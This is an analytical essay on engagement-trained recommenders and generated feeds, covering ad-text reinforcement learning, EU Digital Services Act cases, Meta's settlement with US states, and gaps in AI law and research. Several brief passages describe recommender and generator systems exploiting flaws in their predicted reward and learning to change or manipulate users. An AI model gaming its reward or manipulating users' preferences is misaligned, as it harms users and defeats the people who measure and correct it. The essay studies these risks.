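In late 2025 OpenAI charged developers 10 cents per second for the standard version of its Sora 2 model, or a dollar for a ten-second video. That is about 1,000 times too expensive. OpenAI's own costs may differ from what it charges, and prices for AI models tend to fall quickly, but the gap is so large that the video would still be too expensive even if this estimate were far off.

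A feed like Vibes costs much less per view because many people can watch the same clip. If 1,000 people watch a one-dollar clip, each view costs 0.1 cents, and with a million viewers the cost per view is negligible. A platform could also personalize only a few clips a day, or only the cheap parts, such as the caption or the voice-over. Cost is therefore a much stronger objection to video made for one person than to AI video in general. Text and still images are far cheaper than video, though higher quality still costs more. Meta's researchers found that Muse Image's pictures keep improving as the model spends longer reasoning about each one.

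### Training a generator on clicks

Advertisers had engagement-trained generators before anyone had a personalized video feed. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a language model that suggests alternative wordings for an ad. Advertisers often run one picture with several texts, so Meta has records of which wording drew more clicks. The team used these records in three steps:

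1. They trained a reward model to predict which wordings would draw more clicks.
2. The language model wrote new ad texts, and the reward model scored them.
3. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of text more likely.

In a ten-week live test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who had access to AdLlama, a model trained on clicks, got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those who had access to a model trained to imitate well-written ads. For an ad that 30 out of every 1,000 viewers click, this means about two more clicks per 1,000 viewers. Both groups had an AI writing tool, so the test comes close to isolating the effect of training on clicks. The estimate is imprecise, however, because its p-value of about 0.03 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 13%.

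Even so, the result is large compared with gains from better ad selection. Meta's upgrades to its ad-ranking models in late 2025 raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%. The two figures come from different tests and aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that changing an ad's content can matter as much as changing who sees it.

AdLlama had two limits that a generated feed might not have. It learned from average click rates, so it found wordings that work on people in general rather than on a particular person. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to run, so a person could reject a misleading line that would have drawn clicks.

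A team that included researchers from the Chinese retailer JD has also applied the method to images. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes how they trained a model to generate backgrounds for product photos, using predicted clicks as the reward. They had to add a separate training objective to keep the backgrounds suited to the product. Without such a constraint, a generator can drift toward images that attract clicks but have little to do with the product, much as YouTube's creators once did with thumbnails.

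In mid-2026, Meta introduced a tool for advertisers that uses an ad's measured performance to guide the design of the next one. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, and in late 2025 its video-generation tools had reached a revenue run-rate of $10 billion a year. These figures indicate wide adoption but don't measure how much better the ads perform.

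Zuckerberg and Li said nothing to investors in July to suggest that Meta trains Muse Video on watch time, but the company has most of what it would need to do so. Its ranking models could supply the reward. According to Li, the largest of them can identify high-quality Reels at creation, before viewers have responded. In a simple version that needs no further training, the generator could make twenty drafts and the ranking model could keep the one it scores highest.

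How well this would work depends on how accurate the predictions are for videos unlike any in the training data. Kuaishou's OneRec exploited flaws in its predicted reward even though it was choosing among videos that people had made. A generator could produce clips that no person would have thought to post, including some that score highly only because of errors in the ranking model. It might also make many variations on one successful clip, much as the policy in YouTube's simulation settled on a single video. Developers can correct for this, but it is a reason to doubt that an engagement-trained feed would feel infinite.

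### Labels, filters and the preference for human makers

Many people say they dislike AI content, and platforms have started to accommodate them. In October 2025 Pinterest added a setting for seeing fewer AI images in categories such as beauty and home decor. TikTok announced a slider for AI-generated videos a month later. YouTube had clarified in July 2025 that mass-produced or repetitive videos, which it calls "inauthentic", can't earn ad revenue, though it still pays for original videos made with AI tools.

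*Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta announced its own rules on December 2, 2026. Creators on Instagram and Facebook must label realistic AI images, video and audio. If Meta detects an unlabeled post, it limits the post's reach until the creator discloses the use of AI or wins an appeal. Accounts that keep breaking the rule will no longer appear in recommendations to new people. Pages that feature an AI-generated person will carry the label "AI-generated Page".

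The policy targets deception and leaves most AI content alone. Realistic clips can stay up if they are labeled, and obviously unreal ones don't need a label, which exempts the popular AI-animated dramas about quarrelling fruit. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rules well, given how much unlabeled material is already on its platforms. Enforcement would be easy in a feed that Meta generated itself, since it would know that every clip was artificial. So rules like these could slow people who flood Instagram with fake videos without hindering Zuckerberg's plan.

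Labeling AI-generated content could still reduce demand for it. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues showed people AI-generated artworks randomly labeled "human-created" or "AI-created". Participants gave higher ratings to pictures they believed a person had made. This is evidence of a preference for human makers, but participants were responding to the label, since AI had made all the pictures. People judging art in a survey also have more reason to think about who made it than people scrolling through a feed. A platform could measure the effect in its own feed with an A/B test of the labels.

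If labels did reduce watch time, an engagement-based ranker would show the labelled clips less often, even without a rule against them. But people may keep watching AI videos they say they dislike, and then the ranker would keep showing those videos.

The idea that advertisers will resist has the least support. They are among the heaviest users of generative tools on Meta's platforms, and their spending on video generation was growing nearly three times as fast as Meta's total ad revenue in late 2025. Large brands may still object to their ads appearing next to cheaply made AI clips, which these figures don't address.

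Resistance from copyright owners is better documented, but it may lead to payments rather than a ban. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, three months before Meta launched Vibes with Midjourney's help. Yet Disney later agreed to the deal with OpenAI, which ended because OpenAI gave up on Sora.

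## Whether recommenders are neglected by law and research

The argument's last premise is that lawmakers and safety researchers give recommenders too little attention. Vendrov and Nixon had good reason to say this in 2019, when hardly anyone seemed to work on the problem full-time. In 2026, the claim's accuracy depends on whether "neglected" refers to public concern, law, outside access or safety research.

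Social media already gets a lot of public attention. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) describes concern about the platforms as at an all-time high, with calls in many countries to ban children from them. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports more than 3,000 personal-injury claims in the United States against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, plus about 1,300 lawsuits by school districts. Most of this concern is about children and compulsive use, and less is about feeds gradually changing what adults want, the effect that would make recommenders a powerful form of AI.

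### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), regulates recommenders directly. Every platform that uses one, apart from small companies, must explain in its terms the main parameters that determine what people see. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also:

- offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user
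- assess every year whether their design creates systemic risks, for example to minors, elections or mental health
- take reasonable measures against those risks
- give approved researchers the data they need to study them

The disclosure rule is fairly weak. A platform has to say that shares matter, but not that a share counts for five times as much as a like. The duties to assess and reduce risks reach further because they apply to the design of the recommender. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

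The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and obstructing researchers, not ranking. Two months later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) listed infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a "highly personalised recommender system" among the features at issue. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The maximum fine would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion in revenue that its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a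 Systemic Risk*).

Similar findings against Instagram and Facebook followed in July 2026, and MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that they also covered personalized recommendations. On November 6, the Commission accused TikTok of failing to deal with the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. TikTok rejected this accusation too, calling it "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All these findings are preliminary, so the companies can contest them before the Commission decides.

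The Commission uses "rabbit hole" to mean repetition, such as video after video about sadness, isolation or body image, whether or not the videos become more extreme. Most of the researchers who audited YouTube used the term for increasingly extreme recommendations. The Commission's meaning is closer to a filter bubble, for which the audits found much better evidence. The Commission does not have to prove that the feed made anyone ill. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the case rests on TikTok's duties to assess the risk diligently and take effective measures against it. This makes the law easier to enforce, but we would learn little from a successful case about how much harm the feed does.

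### The settlement between Meta and the states

In the United States, pressure on platforms has come mainly through the courts. Platforms have broad legal protection against claims over content, so plaintiffs argue that the products' design caused the harm. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who blamed her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia on more than a decade of nonstop use of sites including Instagram and YouTube. In New Mexico, a judge ordered Meta to pay about $942 million and limit young users' time and notifications.

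A larger case began in 2023, when a group of states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook young people, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The parties settled in the second week of the trial in Oakland. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Its terms are binding because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it and entered the judgment on August 26, 2026, the day the parties filed it. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still sue.

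News reports put the total at up to $18 billion, including about $1 billion for Texas under a separate agreement. PPC Land (2026) added up the payment tables in the main agreement and got a maximum of $17.2 billion. Meta must pay $12.2 billion of that over ten years whatever happens. This required amount averages about $1.2 billion a year, which is less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue at its mid-2026 rate.

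Meta must pay the other $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent time limits, night blocks and age checks, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily with an independent audit. Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the states at least as much as Meta's conditional payments. The Daily Journal reported that the judge questioned whether these conditions would be met, since the other companies were not parties to the case, but declined to prolong the litigation "for a tweak".

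The same kind of condition determines how strict the limits on users under 18 will be:

| | Under the settlement | If the three competitors follow |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | 2 hours across Instagram and Facebook | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the limits last | 5 years | 10 years |

Only a parent can loosen the daily limit. Meta must also hide like counts by default, mute notifications at night and during school hours, interrupt long sessions, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and check users' ages more reliably. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff and publish summaries of its findings.

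Most of these terms restrict how long teenagers use the apps but don't change how the apps rank content. In an interview for Ortutay (2026), *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, compared this to allowing two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. The comparison assumes that the recommendations are harmful in themselves, which is still in dispute. But Meta can still train its models on teenagers' clicks and watch time, which EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) also objects to.

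A time limit changes what Meta gains from better ranking. Once a teenager reaches the two-hour limit, a more absorbing feed cannot add any minutes that day. Meta can then gain time only by getting them to come back on more days, or by steering them toward messaging or videos of 22 minutes or longer, which don't count toward the limit. The agreement forbids Meta from suggesting either one when the limit is reached, but apparently not from recommending more long videos earlier in the day.

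The one settlement term that deals directly with ranking requires Meta to offer teenagers a chronological home feed by late December 2026. Meta must offer the switch to new teenage users within ten days of identifying them, and then every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calls this a missed opportunity because few people change their default settings. Very few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" reminder until Meta turned it on by default, which supports her point. The regular prompts may help more teenagers switch. About a quarter of the frequent X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using the chronological feed, but they were adults who had sought it out.

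New York and California went further in 2024, passing laws that restrict personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Such laws face constitutional challenges because US courts may treat the ordering of posts as protected speech. The results so far are mixed, according to Jackson. In a settlement, Meta could agree to terms that a legislature might not be able to impose.

### Why AI laws mostly leave recommenders out

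The EU's AI Act counts systems that generate recommendations as AI. Its ban on purposefully manipulative techniques that cause significant harm could therefore apply to a feed, though proving the manipulation would be difficult. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to put the largest social media platforms' recommenders on the Act's list of high-risk systems, but the final law left them off.

The Act's rules for the most advanced models apply only to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar generality requirement and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

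A large recommender could plausibly pass the computing thresholds. Ten thousand processors, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and 10²⁶ in 290. But a model that only predicts whether people will like, share or keep watching is not general-purpose, however much computation goes into it. The language-model-based recommender that Meta is developing might qualify, if it keeps its general abilities. Even then, the catastrophes that the California law addresses are single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a billion people each losing ten minutes a day would not count.

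Companies' safety frameworks have a similar focus. Meta's February 2025 framework concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Both decisions concerned general-purpose models, so neither would have affected a video feed.

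So AI law does neglect recommenders, but law in general does not. Europe leaves them largely to the DSA, whose maximum fine of 6% of turnover is twice the AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models. A lawmaker who wanted to control feeds would have little reason to use a law about computing thresholds. Still, none of these laws requires a company to test, before launching a more capable recommender, whether it changes users' preferences.

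### What outsiders can study

Researchers can download an open-weight language model, retrain it and publish the results, and they can query even a closed one. Outside researchers cannot do the same with the recommenders behind Instagram and TikTok. Releasing the models would not be enough to study them, because their output also depends on a catalogue that changes by the minute and on the histories of billions of people.

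Those histories are private, commercially valuable and hard to anonymize. After Netflix released its 100 million ratings, Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could identify some subscribers by matching the data to public film reviews. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit. Companies still release some data. In 2025 the Russian company Yandex published nearly 5 billion interactions from a million users of its music service, enough to study how prediction improves with scale. But researchers cannot tell from such a log whether different recommendations would have changed the listeners' tastes.

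X's published code shows how the system selects and scores posts, but it doesn't include users' histories or the results of X's A/B tests. Readers can therefore learn that replies affect the score, but not whether rewarding replies made people angrier. Any published weights also soon go out of date.

Researchers have worked around these limits with bots, browser extensions and paid volunteers, mostly on desktop computers. Bluesky is more open. Its posts and likes are public and anyone can build a feed for it, which let Brady and colleagues test their own ranking there. But its users chose it over larger platforms, so they may not be typical.

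The DSA could improve access considerably. Since October 2025, researchers studying systemic risks in the EU have been able to apply to national regulators for platforms' internal data, and the rules list A/B test results as an example of what they can request. Platforms have been slow to provide even public data, and the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over this in October 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The new right covers only data that a platform already has. If TikTok never surveyed its users about what they wanted before and after a change to the feed, researchers cannot get those answers or make TikTok run the experiment.

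In this sense recommenders are neglected compared with language models, although "inaccessible" would be a better word. Plenty of academics want to study them.

### Alternatives to ranking by engagement

Instagram users can now give its recommender written instructions, as Vendrov and Nixon hoped, on a page called "Your Algo", and Facebook has a similar feature, "Shape Your Feed". Meta told investors in July 2026 that early results showed over 80% retention among people who engage with the Facebook feature. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because people who write instructions are probably keener than average, and Meta did not say how many do or how it measured retention. It is also unclear what happens when someone asks for less celebrity gossip and then keeps watching it. If predicted engagement overrides the request, the feature would be of little help to people who want to change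 a habit.

A model law from EPIC, a privacy group, would by default let platforms personalize feeds using only the preferences users state. Platforms could rank content based on behavior only for adults who opt in. But ranking by stated preferences made the feed more one-sided in Milli and colleagues' simulation.

Another approach is to favor posts that people from opposing groups both approve of. X already uses it to decide which of its Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts, to display. In simplified form, the system fits this formula to users' ratings:

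predicted rating = general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Suppose 80% of raters are on the right, with a viewpoint of +1, and the rest are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1. A partisan note with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.8 gets 0.9 from the right and −0.7 from the left, for an average of 0.58. A note with a helpfulness of 0.45 and a viewpoint of 0.1 gets 0.55 and 0.35, for an average of 0.51. The partisan note has the higher average, but the system selects notes by general helpfulness alone, usually with a threshold of 0.40, so it displays only the second note.

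A platform could apply the same formula to likes and rank its feed by the result. It is unclear whether people would enjoy such a feed, because posts that everyone approves of may be dull and the formula corrects only for whichever division it detects. The closest evidence, from other kinds of constructive ranking, is mixed. People liked Stray and colleagues' feeds slightly less than the originals but enjoyed the more diverse Bluesky feed just as much.

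Platforms could also ask people, weeks later, whether the time they spent was worthwhile, and use the answers to choose between versions of the recommender. YouTube's star ratings are a step in this direction, but only for single videos. A large platform could easily collect enough answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of people who call their time worthwhile, a company needs about 39,000 answers in each group. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so a test group with 3% of them contains 60 million people. If only one in a thousand replied, that would still be 60,000 answers, which would be enough if those who replied were reasonably typical. The greater difficulty is that people might use the version they value more less often.

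### Research on changing preferences

Engineers publish many papers on making recommenders more accurate, and social scientists have run field experiments on feeds with tens of thousands of participants. Much less research examines whether a system trained on engagement learns to change its users, which is the question safety researchers would be expected to ask. The main studies of this question are simulations written by a small group of people. Micah Carroll, for instance, co-wrote the 2022 study of preference shifts and two later papers on influence, and then worked on the experiments with manipulative chatbots.

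Researchers have understandably moved toward chatbots, since they can train a small language model on simulated approval and inspect the result within weeks, while the equivalent study of a feed needs a platform's cooperation and months of surveys. Chatbots may also be the more important subject. But on this narrower question, recommenders are still neglected in 2026, and more funding alone would not fix that. Companies already run randomized tests on millions of people and could survey them about what they want at the start and again a year later, but no law or settlement yet requires this.
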